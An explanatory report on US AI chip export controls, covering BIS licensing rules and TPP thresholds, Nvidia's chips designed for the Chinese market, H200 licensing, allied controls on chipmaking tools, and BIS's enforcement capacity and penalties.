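# Practitioners' critiques of how AI chip export controls and related compute rules are carried out

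## What are AI chip export controls, and who criticizes how they are run?

AI chip export controls are rules that limit which buyers and countries can obtain the most powerful processors used to train and run artificial intelligence. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues these rules, decides on licenses and investigates violations. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The rules are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which mostly cover "dual-use" goods, meaning those with both civilian and military uses.

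BIS first restricted advanced AI chips for China as a whole in October 2022 and has revised the limits several times since. In January 2025 the Biden administration added the AI diffusion rule, a plan for licensing such chips worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the plan. It removed most of the plan in a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client alert. The new rule also restricts remote access, meaning the use of chips in a data center over a network without possessing them. BIS administers the rule, but its press release (BIS, 2026) credited the drafting to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

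AI chip export controls are the main working example of compute governance, the attempt to steer AI development by controlling or monitoring the chips and data centers it needs. Governance focuses on chips because they are physical goods that someone has to manufacture and carry across a border, whereas anyone who holds a trained AI model can copy the file. Few firms can make the chips. The American companies Nvidia and AMD design most of the advanced AI chips on the open market, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates nearly all of those, and the factory equipment comes largely from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. Developers also need chips in bulk. Developing a leading model can take tens of thousands of chips running for months, so a buyer who smuggles in a few dozen gains little. Remote access is a weak point in this reasoning, since a customer can rent computing power without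 moving a chip.

### What counts as an advanced chip

BIS describes most controlled goods by measurable performance. In the October 2023 rule, which the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) sets out in full, a rechargeable battery cell comes under control if it stores more than 350 watt-hours per kilogram. For AI chips the chief measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

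TPP ≈ peak trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-center chip, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. Multiplying by bit length keeps a chip from scoring higher just because it uses shorter numbers. The H100 performs about half as many 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is the same when calculated from those.

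BIS's second measure is performance density, which Blank Rome's *Breaking down the Latest National Security Tech Regulations* defines as TPP divided by the area of silicon on the chip. The guide, by two trade lawyers, notes that BIS controls data center chips more strictly than others because developers train large models in data centers.

### One shipment, step by step

Suppose an American manufacturer sells 100 servers to a Malaysian company that is building a data center in Malaysia. Each server holds eight H100s, so the order totals 800 chips and about 12.7 million TPP. Under BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR*, the part of the rulebook that guides exporters through the rest, five facts determine the manufacturer's obligations: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what the recipient will do with it, and what else the recipient does.

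The manufacturer first determines where the item falls on the Commerce Control List. Advanced chips fall under entry 3A090, and computers that contain them under 4A090. Exporters may classify their own goods or ask BIS to do it, but a wrong classification does not excuse a missing license. The trade lawyer Giovanna Cinelli (2024), in *Key Economic Strategies for Leveling the U.S.-China Playing Field*, compared a classification error to tainted evidence in a trial, because it spoils every decision based on it. She said the two mistakes BIS cites most often in civil cases are misclassification and failure to identify a sanctioned party.

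The next factor is the destination. The 2022 and 2023 rules required licenses for advanced chips bound for China and several dozen other countries. They also required a license anywhere in the world if the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. In November 2026, BIS added Malaysia to the country list, along with Indonesia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion (the movement of goods to a user or place the authorization does not allow). Qualifying American-owned buyers in those five countries are exempt, subject to reporting. The buyer in this example is Malaysian-owned, so the sale needs a license.

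The manufacturer also has to screen the buyer against government lists. The best known is the Entity List, which names foreign companies and people whom the US government considers involved, or at risk of becoming involved, in activities against its security or foreign policy interests. Exporters need a license to send listed parties some or all goods subject to the EAR, depending on the entry. Because the list identifies parties by name, a business that a listed company sells may not be covered. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the listed Chinese company Huawei sold its Honor business to a government consortium in November 2020 and reportedly moved some research teams and design capabilities with it. BIS never listed Honor, which resumed dealing with American suppliers.

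An exporter may also need a license because of how the chips will be used. Under the November 2026 rule, it needs one if it knows that the chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or the other embargoed countries. That threshold is equivalent to 758 H100s. Our Malaysian company could rent 750 of its 800 chips to a Chinese customer and stay below it, provided the company had no other data center that BIS regarded as linked to this one.

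If a shipment requires a license, the manufacturer checks for a license exception, which lets it ship without applying if the shipment meets every stated condition. If no exception covers the shipment, the manufacturer applies to BIS for a license. Under instructions that the customs-information site CustomsMobile reproduced in August 2026, applicants had to state the total TPP of each AI item, adding it up chip by chip.

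BIS reviews license applications with other departments, chiefly Defense, State and Energy. BIS's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial* gives it nine days to approve an application, return it, signal a denial or refer it to those departments. They then have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. If a department gives no reasoned answer in that time, BIS treats it as having no objection. Disagreements go to an Operating Committee, then to a committee of assistant secretaries, then to a cabinet-level board, and finally to the President. The whole process has a limit of 90 days, but this does not count time spent questioning the applicant, negotiating license conditions, consulting foreign governments or checking the buyer before licensing. These steps can take a long time, so an applicant can wait much longer than 90 days without anyone missing a deadline.

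Few license applications are escalated. Kevin Wolf (2023), in *Reviewing the Bureau of Industry and Security, Part I*, told a House subcommittee that BIS processed 41,446 applications in fiscal year 2021. Of these, 568 went to the Operating Committee and 80, or about one in 500, went to the committee of assistant secretaries. Wolf, who chaired the latter committee from 2010 to 2017, recalled that almost all its decisions were unanimous. He also warned against treating high approval rates as a sign of lax review. Companies rarely spend money on applications they expect to lose, so the worst proposals never enter the statistics.

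Once it has its license, the manufacturer files the classification and license number electronically with the government, puts a destination control statement on the invoice and shipping document, and keeps its records for five years. BIS can later send officers to check that the servers are where the license allows, though the Congressional Research Service notes that BIS has had trouble inspecting licensed users in China. The restrictions continue after delivery. If the data center later switches from Malaysian to Chinese customers and crosses the 12 million threshold, the change of use can require a license, even from a company that had no part in the original sale.

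### How US law reaches chips made abroad

TSMC makes H100s in Taiwan. A company could build them into servers there and ship the servers to Malaysia without passing through the United States, and ordinary export law would not apply. The foreign direct product rule can cover such cases because it makes some foreign-made goods subject to the EAR based on how they were made.

Under BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a foreign-made advanced chip can qualify in two ways. It may be the direct product of specified US technology or software, such as design tools. Or it may come from a factory that is itself a direct product of US technology or software, or that has an essential piece of equipment, including testing equipment, that is. American technology is so widespread in chip production that, as Blank Rome's lawyers observe, the rule in practice covers a broad array of foreign goods.

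The rule also has a destination test. For advanced chips, the test once applied mainly to shipments bound for listed countries or for companies headquartered in embargoed ones. The diffusion rule extended it worldwide, and the November 2026 rule kept that change. As a result, every seller of advanced chips has to work through the steps above to find out whether a sale needs an American license.

BIS has enforced its jurisdiction over foreign-made items. Wolf pointed to a $300 million penalty, then the largest stand-alone administrative penalty in the agency's history, against an American company and a foreign affiliate for shipping such items to Huawei. But he worried that, over the longer run, foreign customers who cannot predict where US jurisdiction will extend next have a reason to design American parts and equipment out of their products, including harmless ones. He therefore wanted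 allied governments to adopt matching controls, which would also cover goods made without any American technology.

### What an exporter is taken to know

Several of these requirements depend on "knowledge". The EAR definition, as BIS quoted it in a 2004 proposal to amend it, includes "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. Officials may infer that awareness if a person consciously disregards known facts or willfully avoids learning the facts.

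In practice, the test depends on "red flags", signs that a sale may not be what it seems. The Malaysian buyer might have almost no business history, offer cash for an order that would normally be financed, turn down routine installation and give a freight forwarder as the final address. Under BIS's guidance, the manufacturer should then investigate. If the answers do not explain the oddities and it ships anyway, it risks being found to have "known" about a violation. The ban on proceeding with such knowledge also covers related shipping, financing and other services, so a freight company or a bank can be liable too. Without red flags or an express requirement to check, the manufacturer may take its customer's word and has no general duty to verify it. But it may not deliberately avoid information, for instance by telling its sales staff to steer customers away from talking about end use.

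Critics have attacked this knowledge standard from opposite directions, though I think their complaints are compatible. Export Law Blog, discussing a BIS case against the company Amplifier Research, complained that the definition leaves unclear when a company, as opposed to a person, knows something. BIS's guidance states that an employee's knowledge can count as the firm's, but also that the guidance cannot change or interpret the EAR. The Congressional Research Service is concerned that the standard limits how far firms are liable for knowing where their products end up.

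A large firm with thousands of employees cannot tell in advance whose suspicions will count against it. A smuggler with a plausible company and tidy paperwork also gives the seller no warning signs to disregard.

### Who objects, and to what

People who criticize these rules from experience see different parts of the process. Licensing officials see applications and arguments between departments but learn little about buyers who never apply. Enforcement agents see shell companies, false end-use statements and servers that turn up at the wrong address. Because their evidence comes from detected schemes, it is a poor guide to how many succeed.

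Trade lawyers notice where the rules give their clients no clear answer. Cinelli's example was the October 2022 chip rule, which BIS revised in October 2023 and corrected in April 2024, at one point restoring controls on items it had left out. After each change, companies had to reclassify products and redo their checks. More recently, Morrison Foerster's lawyers called some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier data-center deployments "contestable".

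Chip makers know what the hardware can do and how long a redesign takes, but they often sell through server builders and distributors and can lose track of the final user. Cloud operators see accounts, payments and how much computing each customer uses. They may still not know who is behind an account, even though a customer's ultimate parent company matters a great deal under the November 2026 rule. People also move between these groups. Wolf, for example, had been a senior licensing official and was a partner in a law firm's trade practice by the time he testified. Many of the critics also have money at stake, which affects how much weight their testimony can carry.

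Critics raise three kinds of objections, which the 12 million TPP threshold for remote access can illustrate. One critic may reject the goal and argue that Chinese companies should be free to rent American chips, perhaps because renting keeps them dependent on American suppliers. Another may accept the goal but think the rule is badly designed, because the threshold is too high or too low, or because operators can avoid it by separating their sites. A third may accept the threshold but doubt that anyone can carry out the rule, since operators cannot reliably trace every customer's ownership and BIS cannot inspect every data center.

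Judging the controls' goal, design and execution requires different evidence for each. A count of smuggled chips cannot show whether the United States should restrict China, and a persuasive case for restriction does not help an operator identify a customer. The practitioners' critiques examined here mainly concern design and execution, and they address the goal only where critics mix it with the other two. Critics often do this, commonly when they complain about individual licenses. Wolf advised legislators who disliked a license to look first at the licensing policy in the regulations, because officials who approve a sale that the policy allows have carried out the rule as written.

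## Why have the chip limits been rewritten so often?

BIS set its first performance limits for AI chips in October 2022 and has repeatedly changed the limits or the licensing policy attached to them. The early changes came after Nvidia designed chips that fell just below the existing numerical limits. From the summer of 2025, the changes had more to do with dealings between Washington and Beijing than with new chips.

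### The A800 and H800

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a license for export to China if it both scored at least 4,800 on a measure close to today's TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. Link speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another. Nvidia's A100, then a standard data-center chip, scored 4,992 and had links of exactly 600 GB/s.

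The limit covered only chips that met thresholds for both calculation speed and the speed of their links to other chips. Nvidia slowed the A100's links to 400 GB/s and sold the result in China as the A800. It then cut the newer H100's links from 900 to 400 GB/s and sold that version as the H800. Both kept their full speed for AI calculations. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. Slow links hurt training, but DeepSeek's engineers wrote software that keeps chips calculating while data is on its way.

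In October 2023 BIS dropped the condition about links, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. A TPP limit alone would have invited another workaround, however. A designer could split one powerful chip into several small ones, each scoring under 4,800, and a Chinese buyer could simply order more of them. BIS therefore added performance density, which is high for small chips that pack in a lot of computing power. For data-center chips going to China, the limits were now:

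| TPP | Performance density | What the exporter had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | get a license |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | get a license |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | notify BIS, which could then demand a license |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | notify BIS, which could then demand a license |

Nvidia announced three more chips for China the following month. The L2 has a TPP of 1,544, below the limit of 1,600. The L20 has a TPP of 1,912, but its density is about 3.14, below the limit of 3.2. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368, below the limit of 2,400. All three are within 4 percent of a limit, yet low enough that Nvidia would not even have had to notify BIS.

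### What TPP missed about the H20

The H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives the following comparison:

H20: 148 × 16 = 2,368  
Limit: 2,400  
H100: about 15,800

The H20's TPP of 2,368 was 32 points under the limit and about 15 percent of the H100's. Its density also had to stay below 3.2. The chip has about 814 square millimeters of silicon, so its density was about 2.9 (2,368 ÷ 814).

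TPP leaves out memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads data from its own memory. Here the H20 is better than the H100:

| Chip | TPP | Links to other chips | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 GB/s | 4,000 GB/s |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 GB/s | 4,800 GB/s |

Memory bandwidth matters most when a finished model is generating text. A model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), each stored in one byte, takes up 70 gigabytes. The chip has to read all 70 gigabytes for every token, or small piece of text, that the model produces. Reading them takes the H20 about 17.5 milliseconds and the H100 about 21. The calculations take about half a millisecond on the H20 and less than a tenth of a millisecond on the H100. So for a single user, the H20 produces text almost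 20 percent faster, despite having less than a sixth of the TPP.

The comparison changes for commercial operators, who serve many users at once and can read the model once to produce a token for each of them. In this simplified example, the H20's calculations take as long as its reading when there are about 37 simultaneous users. Beyond that number, calculating speed starts to limit the H20, and the H100 soon overtakes it. The H20 was a good chip for running models but a poor one for building them, because it is much slower than the H100 at training.

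BIS dealt with memory in stages. In December 2024 it restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, but it exempted memory already mounted on a processor, so H20 sales continued. In April 2025 BIS told Nvidia by letter that the H20 needed a license, as did any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth. BIS can impose a license requirement on a single company by letter without publishing a new rule, so the H20 still met the published limits.

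### From a ban to a share of the proceeds

According to Becher in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the April restriction lasted about three months before the administration assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments. In August 2025 BIS approved sales of the H20 and AMD's comparable MI308, on terms that gave the US government 15 percent of the proceeds.

The Congressional Research Service pointed to two possible legal problems with this arrangement. The Constitution forbids federal taxes on exports, and ECRA forbids BIS to charge fees for considering or issuing licenses. Some former officials complained more broadly that the United States had previously refused to bargain over national security decisions and was now doing so for money. After the approval, China's government raised security concerns about the H20 and effectively blacklisted another chip that Nvidia had designed for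 the Chinese market.

Later in 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which is essentially an H100 with better memory. It has more than six times the TPP of the H20, which his administration had blocked that April.

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began reviewing license applications case by case, instead of presuming denial, for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The limits now took account of memory, but BIS seems to have fitted them to products already on sale. AMD's MI325X, one of the two chips it gave as examples, has a TPP of about 20,900 and memory bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s.

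The rule came with conditions. An independent American laboratory has to test a sample from every shipment. Total shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States, and sales to China may not delay American orders. The Chinese buyer has to screen the people who use the chips remotely.

The government also switched to collecting its money through a 25 percent tariff, charged when the chips enter the United States on their way to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so shipping it directly to China would avoid American customs. But Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) points out that BIS still presumes denial for shipments to China from abroad, so a seller who wants the more favorable review has to bring the chips through the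 United States and pay the tariff. A tariff on imports is easier to defend than a charge on exports, although a challenger could argue that this tariff is effectively an export charge.

### Where H200 licensing stands

BIS has approved far more H200 sales than Nvidia has completed. By May 11, 2026, it had approved 879,868 H200s and MI325Xs for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that H200 exports to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

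China was by then holding up imports. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, described the first deliveries Beijing allowed, in August. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. On November 17 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said, without giving a reason, that the company had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume.

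Reuters had reported earlier that month that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing's approval. Even at $20,000 each, those chips would be worth $12 billion, five times what Nvidia reported for the quarter. Either most of them did not count as sales in that period, or the estimate is too high.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 20 that chip sales to China needed no further restrictions, and BIS still cited the January rule as the basis for its decisions. At the start of December 2026, the case-by-case policy for H200 licenses therefore remained in place and companies held approvals, but Nvidia was shipping no H200s to China.

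### Is designing to the limit a loophole?

Chip makers object that they are penalized for obeying the law when the limits change unpredictably. A designer needs a known limit and many months to develop a product that meets it, and if the limit then changes, the product may have no other market. Nvidia has warned investors in its annual reports that repeated rule changes burden the company and its customers.

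The history gives them some support. In October 2023 BIS published new limits with about 30 days' notice, then told Nvidia within a week that the limits took effect immediately for its main products. The H20 complied with the published limits for about 17 months before the April 2025 letter, which left Nvidia with billions of dollars' worth of chips it could not sell as planned.

Supporters of the controls reply that Nvidia knew what BIS was trying to prevent and still designed chips to fall just under the limits. In their view, a company that aims 1 percent below a limit accepts the risk that the limit will change. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned publicly in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around a limit in a way that let China develop AI, she would control the new chip the next day. The Congressional Research Service also treats such chips as a corporate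 workaround.

This reply works well for the H800 but less well for the H20. BIS wanted to keep China from training advanced models, and with the H800 Nvidia sold China a chip with all the computing speed of the one BIS had just restricted. With the H20, Nvidia had given up most of the performance that BIS measured, and companies get little guidance from a rule if they can be faulted for staying within it. The H20's memory bandwidth was known, so BIS could have added a memory limit much sooner if it thought that bandwidth was dangerous.

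The reply does not work for the reversals that followed. No designer could have deduced from the technical rules that BIS would block the H20 in April and that the president would offer China the far more powerful H200 before the end of the year. In 2025 BIS also told makers of chip-design software that they needed licenses for sales to China, then withdrew the requirement in July after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for American firms. Companies can plan for a strict or a lenient policy much more easily than for one that depends on trade negotiations.

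The January 2026 rule removes most of the incentive to design special chips for its more favorable review. A chip qualifies only if it was already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. The volume cap has a similar effect, because it limits exports to half of a chip's American sales, so a chip with no American sales could not be exported under the rule. But the rule creates other difficulties for exporters, who have to vouch for matters such as American supply and their customers' security. *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, a guide from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, warns of "certification risk".

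Some members of Congress want to take part of the decision away from the executive branch. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, would let Congress block exports of advanced chips to adversary nations, according to Lawfare. The bill would also write performance limits at about the level of the H20 and MI308 into law, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports*. This would give chip designers a more stable limit. But Nvidia announced new chips only about a month after the 2023 limits, and Congress would struggle to amend a statute that quickly.

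### What if another country sells the same thing?

Even a well-designed limit achieves little if the buyer can get an equivalent product elsewhere, which is Wolf's main argument against relying on controls that only one country imposes. If the United States bars a sale to China and a foreign competitor makes the sale instead, China still gets the item, and the American company loses revenue it could have spent on research. Wolf therefore prefers matching controls by allies. Congress accepted much of this reasoning in ECRA, which states that unilateral controls are generally less effective when the item is widely available abroad.

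Signs of this problem appeared as soon as BIS issued the October 2022 rule, which also covered chipmaking equipment. Clete Willems, a trade lawyer at Wolf's firm, told a House committee that Dutch and Japanese companies had suggested the rule would help their business in China (WorldECR, *US must work closer with allies over semiconductor exports rules*). Reinsch (2024) later argued in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* that the controls were driving China to develop its own tools and buy more from third countries.

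Chris McGuire, who had worked on export control policy at the White House and the State Department, proposed a different remedy at a House hearing on chipmaking tools in November 2025, where Wolf also testified. In his testimony, *Protecting the Foundation*, McGuire (2025) agreed that the Netherlands and Japan had not fully matched American controls and that American firms were losing market share as a result. But he thought the United States could close the gap by using the foreign direct product rule, which already gives BIS authority over many goods made abroad.

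BIS had exempted 33 allied countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, from the relevant part of that rule. McGuire proposed suspending the exemptions until those countries adopted matching controls. Medill on the Hill quoted him as saying the controls "would be nearly impossible for any company to design around", because American technology is so common in the supply chain.

Wolf and McGuire agree about much of the problem, but they differ over how hard Washington should push its allies and, to some extent, over how far ahead to look. Both could be right, since McGuire's point about American technology is about the supply chain as it is now, while Wolf worries that foreign firms might design American parts out over many years.

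### The record for chips

US export controls have been very effective at stopping suppliers in third countries from selling finished AI chips to China. Wolf himself explained why in a comment to the New York Times that his law firm, Akin, reproduced. Every chip factory uses some American tools, and even one among a hundred foreign tools is enough to bring the factory's output under the foreign direct product rule. When BIS applied a version of this rule to Huawei in 2020, TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders. China has not found a Dutch, Japanese or Korean alternative to the H100.

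The competition has come from inside China instead. Huawei sells its own Ascend AI chips, and according to James, Chinese chips had "cornered" the domestic market by August 2026. BIS declared in May 2025 that Huawei had developed the Ascend chips in violation of American controls and warned companies not to use them. But unlike TSMC, a Chinese factory that already has its equipment can ignore such a warning.

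It is less clear how far the controls caused this. They gave Chinese companies a strong reason to buy local chips, but Beijing had made self-sufficiency a national goal in 2014, eight years before the first limits. Beijing also held back imports of the H200 after Washington had approved them, even though Chinese companies needed more computing power. Looser American limits therefore probably would not have kept the market open for Nvidia indefinitely.

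### The record for chipmaking tools

Wolf's argument is much stronger for chipmaking tools, because foreign companies make many of the best ones. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns on chips. The Dutch government agreed to restrict these machines and has not let ASML ship them to China.

Controls have been looser on the previous generation of lithography machines, which use deep ultraviolet light. Chinese factories can use these machines to make fairly advanced chips by exposing each layer several times. The Netherlands and Japan tightened their rules in 2023 after negotiations with Washington, but they left gaps in the coverage of particular factories, components and servicing. Ball told the hearing that the United States had kept the most advanced chips from China, but not the equipment for making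 them. He called the outcome the "worst of both worlds" because American firms lost sales and China kept advancing.

A House investigation found in October 2025 that inconsistent rules had let Chinese companies legally buy nearly $40 billion of advanced tools, according to PYMNTS's *US Lawmakers Sound Alarm Over China's Access to Advanced Chip Tools* (2025). The total includes sales by American toolmakers as well as by ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, so gaps in allied controls cannot explain all of it, and Washington could have stopped some of the sales by itself.

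McGuire's remedy had not really been tested on tools when he proposed it, because the Netherlands and Japan were still exempt. The success against TSMC is encouraging, and ASML depends on light sources that it makes in San Diego. But the Dutch and Japanese governments might resist an order aimed at some of their most important companies. Capstone's *The US' Unprecedented Threat to Foreign Semiconductor Firms* explains that under the proposed MATCH Act, the United States would apply its own controls on deep ultraviolet machines and their servicing if allies did not adopt comparable ones.

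Washington's dealings over chips may make allied cooperation harder to get. At the November 2025 hearing, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove warned that foreign governments could now see new restrictions as a return to the trade war rather than a security measure. The United States has since begun collecting 25 percent on H200s bound for China, which makes it awkward to ask the Dutch and Japanese to give up their own sales there.

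## Does the export-control agency have the capacity to do its job?

BIS decides about 30,000 license applications a year and also has to catch people who ship controlled goods without a license. Its Export Administration staff writes the rules and handles applications, and a separate staff, Export Enforcement, investigates violations. Most of the new money the administration has requested for BIS would go to enforcement, while exporters complain mainly about licensing.

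### What Congress has provided

BIS is small, but it has grown. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2025 that BIS's funding had roughly doubled between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, and its funded positions had risen from 403 to 585. Its workload also grew because it took over licensing for certain firearms from the State Department and made much more use of controls on China and Russia. Raimondo complained in December 2023 that BIS's budget was about $200 million, the cost of a few fighter jets.

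Some of that money was insecure because Congress had designated $20 million of the agency's $191 million as emergency funding. In 2025 the White House budget office froze billions of dollars in such funding, and Export Compliance Manager's *Mixed Messaging* (2025) reported that the freeze had drawn the Senate Banking Committee into a dispute over BIS's budget.

The administration nevertheless asked Congress for far more:

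| Fiscal year | Request | House committee | Senate committee | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $303 million | $303 million | $211 million | $235 million |
| 2027 | $450 million | $450 million | $414 million | no full-year law by early December 2026 |

The committee figures for 2026 come from Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025) and *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version* (2025), and the enacted figure comes from the House Appropriations Committee's *Final FY26 CJS Minibus Summary*. The House committee approved its 2027 bill by 32 votes to 28 in May, as it announced in *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). The Senate figure is from a November draft, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and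 Justice, Science, and Related Agencies* (2026).

Congress has not yet decided how much funding BIS will get for 2027. The agency is operating under a stopgap law that appears to expire on December 11, 2026, judging by the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026). Stopgap laws usually hold agencies to about the previous year's rate of spending, which was $235 million for BIS.

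Enforcement received about $36 million of the $44 million that Congress added to the Bureau of Industry and Security's budget. The enforcement budget was $86 million in 2024, according to the bureau's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026*, and had risen to $122 million by 2026, according to *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler's 2026 testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

The 2027 request shifts further toward enforcement. Kessler asked for $301 million for enforcement and an increase from 299 positions to 669. The 370 new positions would be 290 agents, 23 support staff and 57 people to generate leads and prosecute cases, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) and Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*.

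Kessler requested $11.7 million and 38 engineers and other technical experts for Export Administration, apart from its tariff investigations. Even these experts would mainly support enforcement, by determining whether items that agents seize needed a license, which they may have to testify about in court. The law firm Sheppard Mullin's *More Guards, No Guides* described the increase as "focused almost entirely on enforcement rather than licensing support".

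### How many cases can an agent handle?

BIS's main evidence of a shortage is its agents' workload. In the summary of its 2026 budget request, it put the average at 26 cases per agent, plus 19 leads. The detailed request a few pages later gives 23 cases without explaining the difference. Both figures are more than twice the 6 to 10 cases that BIS reported FBI and Homeland Security agents typically handle in similar work.

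BIS wanted 193 more agents to bring its average caseload down to that range. Its roughly 150 criminal investigators averaged 23 cases each, or about 3,450 in total. Divided among 343 agents, that would be about 10 each, the top of the range, if the larger staff opened no new cases. Congress funded only 52 more enforcement positions, and even if all of them had gone to agents, the average would still be about 17.

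These figures come from an agency asking for money, and cases vary widely in difficulty. But other evidence suggests there are too few agents for the work. David Peters, the assistant secretary for export enforcement, told a House subcommittee in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (2026) that violators "exploit our limited numbers". Kessler testified five months later that the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger", although his request would little more than double it.

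AI chips are also a small part of what the agents do. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2025* lists 63 criminal convictions from that year, leaving out two that a court had sealed. Of the 63, 28 involve guns, gun parts or ammunition. Others involve aircraft parts for Russia, stolen night-vision equipment and unregistered pesticides, and none involves AI chips. Chip cases take time to reach a conviction, so the list understates current work on them, but any new agent will join an office with many other duties.

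Matthew Axelrod, who ran export enforcement under President Biden, tried to make better use of the agents he had. In June 2022 he announced that BIS would resolve minor cases without fines, leaving more time for serious ones, in which it would seek much larger penalties.

Better software could also help the existing staff do more. In 2022 Gregory Allen and two colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, wrote that enforcement analysts searched for shell companies largely with web searches and spreadsheets. Peters listed "advanced analytics" among the things BIS would buy with its new money.

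### Officers overseas

Officials have given different counts of BIS's staff abroad. In its 2026 budget request, from mid-2025, BIS cited 12 export control officers in ten cities and asked for 18 more. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) reports that Kessler defended the same increase, from 12 to 30, before Congress. In July 2026, however, he spoke of going from 25 to 65.

The two starting points are a year apart, and Kessler's second figure is for "enforcement officials stationed overseas", which may include people other than export control officers. The most likely explanation is that the 2026 appropriation paid for some of the 18 posts. But 25 may be the number of funded posts rather than the number of people already working abroad.

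The officers' main job is to visit foreign buyers for end-use checks. BIS completed 1,840 checks in fiscal 2025, up from about 1,440 the year before, and its overseas officers did about 88 percent of them. If there were still 12 officers, each averaged about 135 checks, or more than two a week, on top of other duties. Singapore was the only Southeast Asian post on the 2025 list, so an officer there would probably have had to cover a data center like the Malaysian one described earlier.

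Only 54 of the checks took place before BIS decided on a license, in a year when it processed about 30,500 applications. The rest took place after delivery, when a visit can establish that servers are missing but the buyer may already be gone.

### What the penalties show

Officials answer doubts about enforcement by pointing to penalties. BIS reported about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties in calendar year 2025, compared with $16 million in 2024. Kessler cited three civil cases in particular:

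| Company | Civil penalty | What BIS penalized |
|---|---|---|
| Cadence Design Systems | $95 million | chip-design software and hardware for a Chinese military university |
| Applied Materials | $252 million | chipmaking equipment for a company on the Entity List |
| Bosch | $36 million | microelectronics and automotive software that reached a company on the Entity List |

These are substantial cases, but comparing them with 2024 makes them look especially large. The $300 million penalty that Wolf cited, against the disk-drive maker Seagate, dates from April 2023 and nearly equals the total for 2025. Kessler's claim that penalties were "anemic" before the Trump administration fits 2024 much better than 2023.

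A few large cases also dominate the totals. Civil penalties, criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution came to about $279 million in fiscal 2025. Cadence accounts for about $174 million of this, and a fraud involving helicopter parts in the Philippines for another $75 million. All other cases produced about $30 million, roughly what BIS reported for all of the previous year. The Applied Materials penalty alone is more than twice the civil total for 2025.

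Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a House subcommittee in April 2026 that new agents would pay for themselves. Peters supported the claim by comparing what his unit brought in during fiscal 2025 with its budget of $87 million, but without the two biggest cases, the unit would have recovered only about a third of its cost. More agents might well find more big cases, as BIS argues, but one good year is weak evidence. Fines also don't measure prevention, since an office that stopped every illegal shipment in advance would collect none.

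The totals are even less informative about chip diversion. Cadence, Applied Materials and Bosch are established companies with assets to lose and records that investigators can demand, but diverted AI chips often pass through small intermediaries that can close down once an investigator contacts them. BIS has helped bring criminal cases over such schemes, but it does not know how many others it missed.

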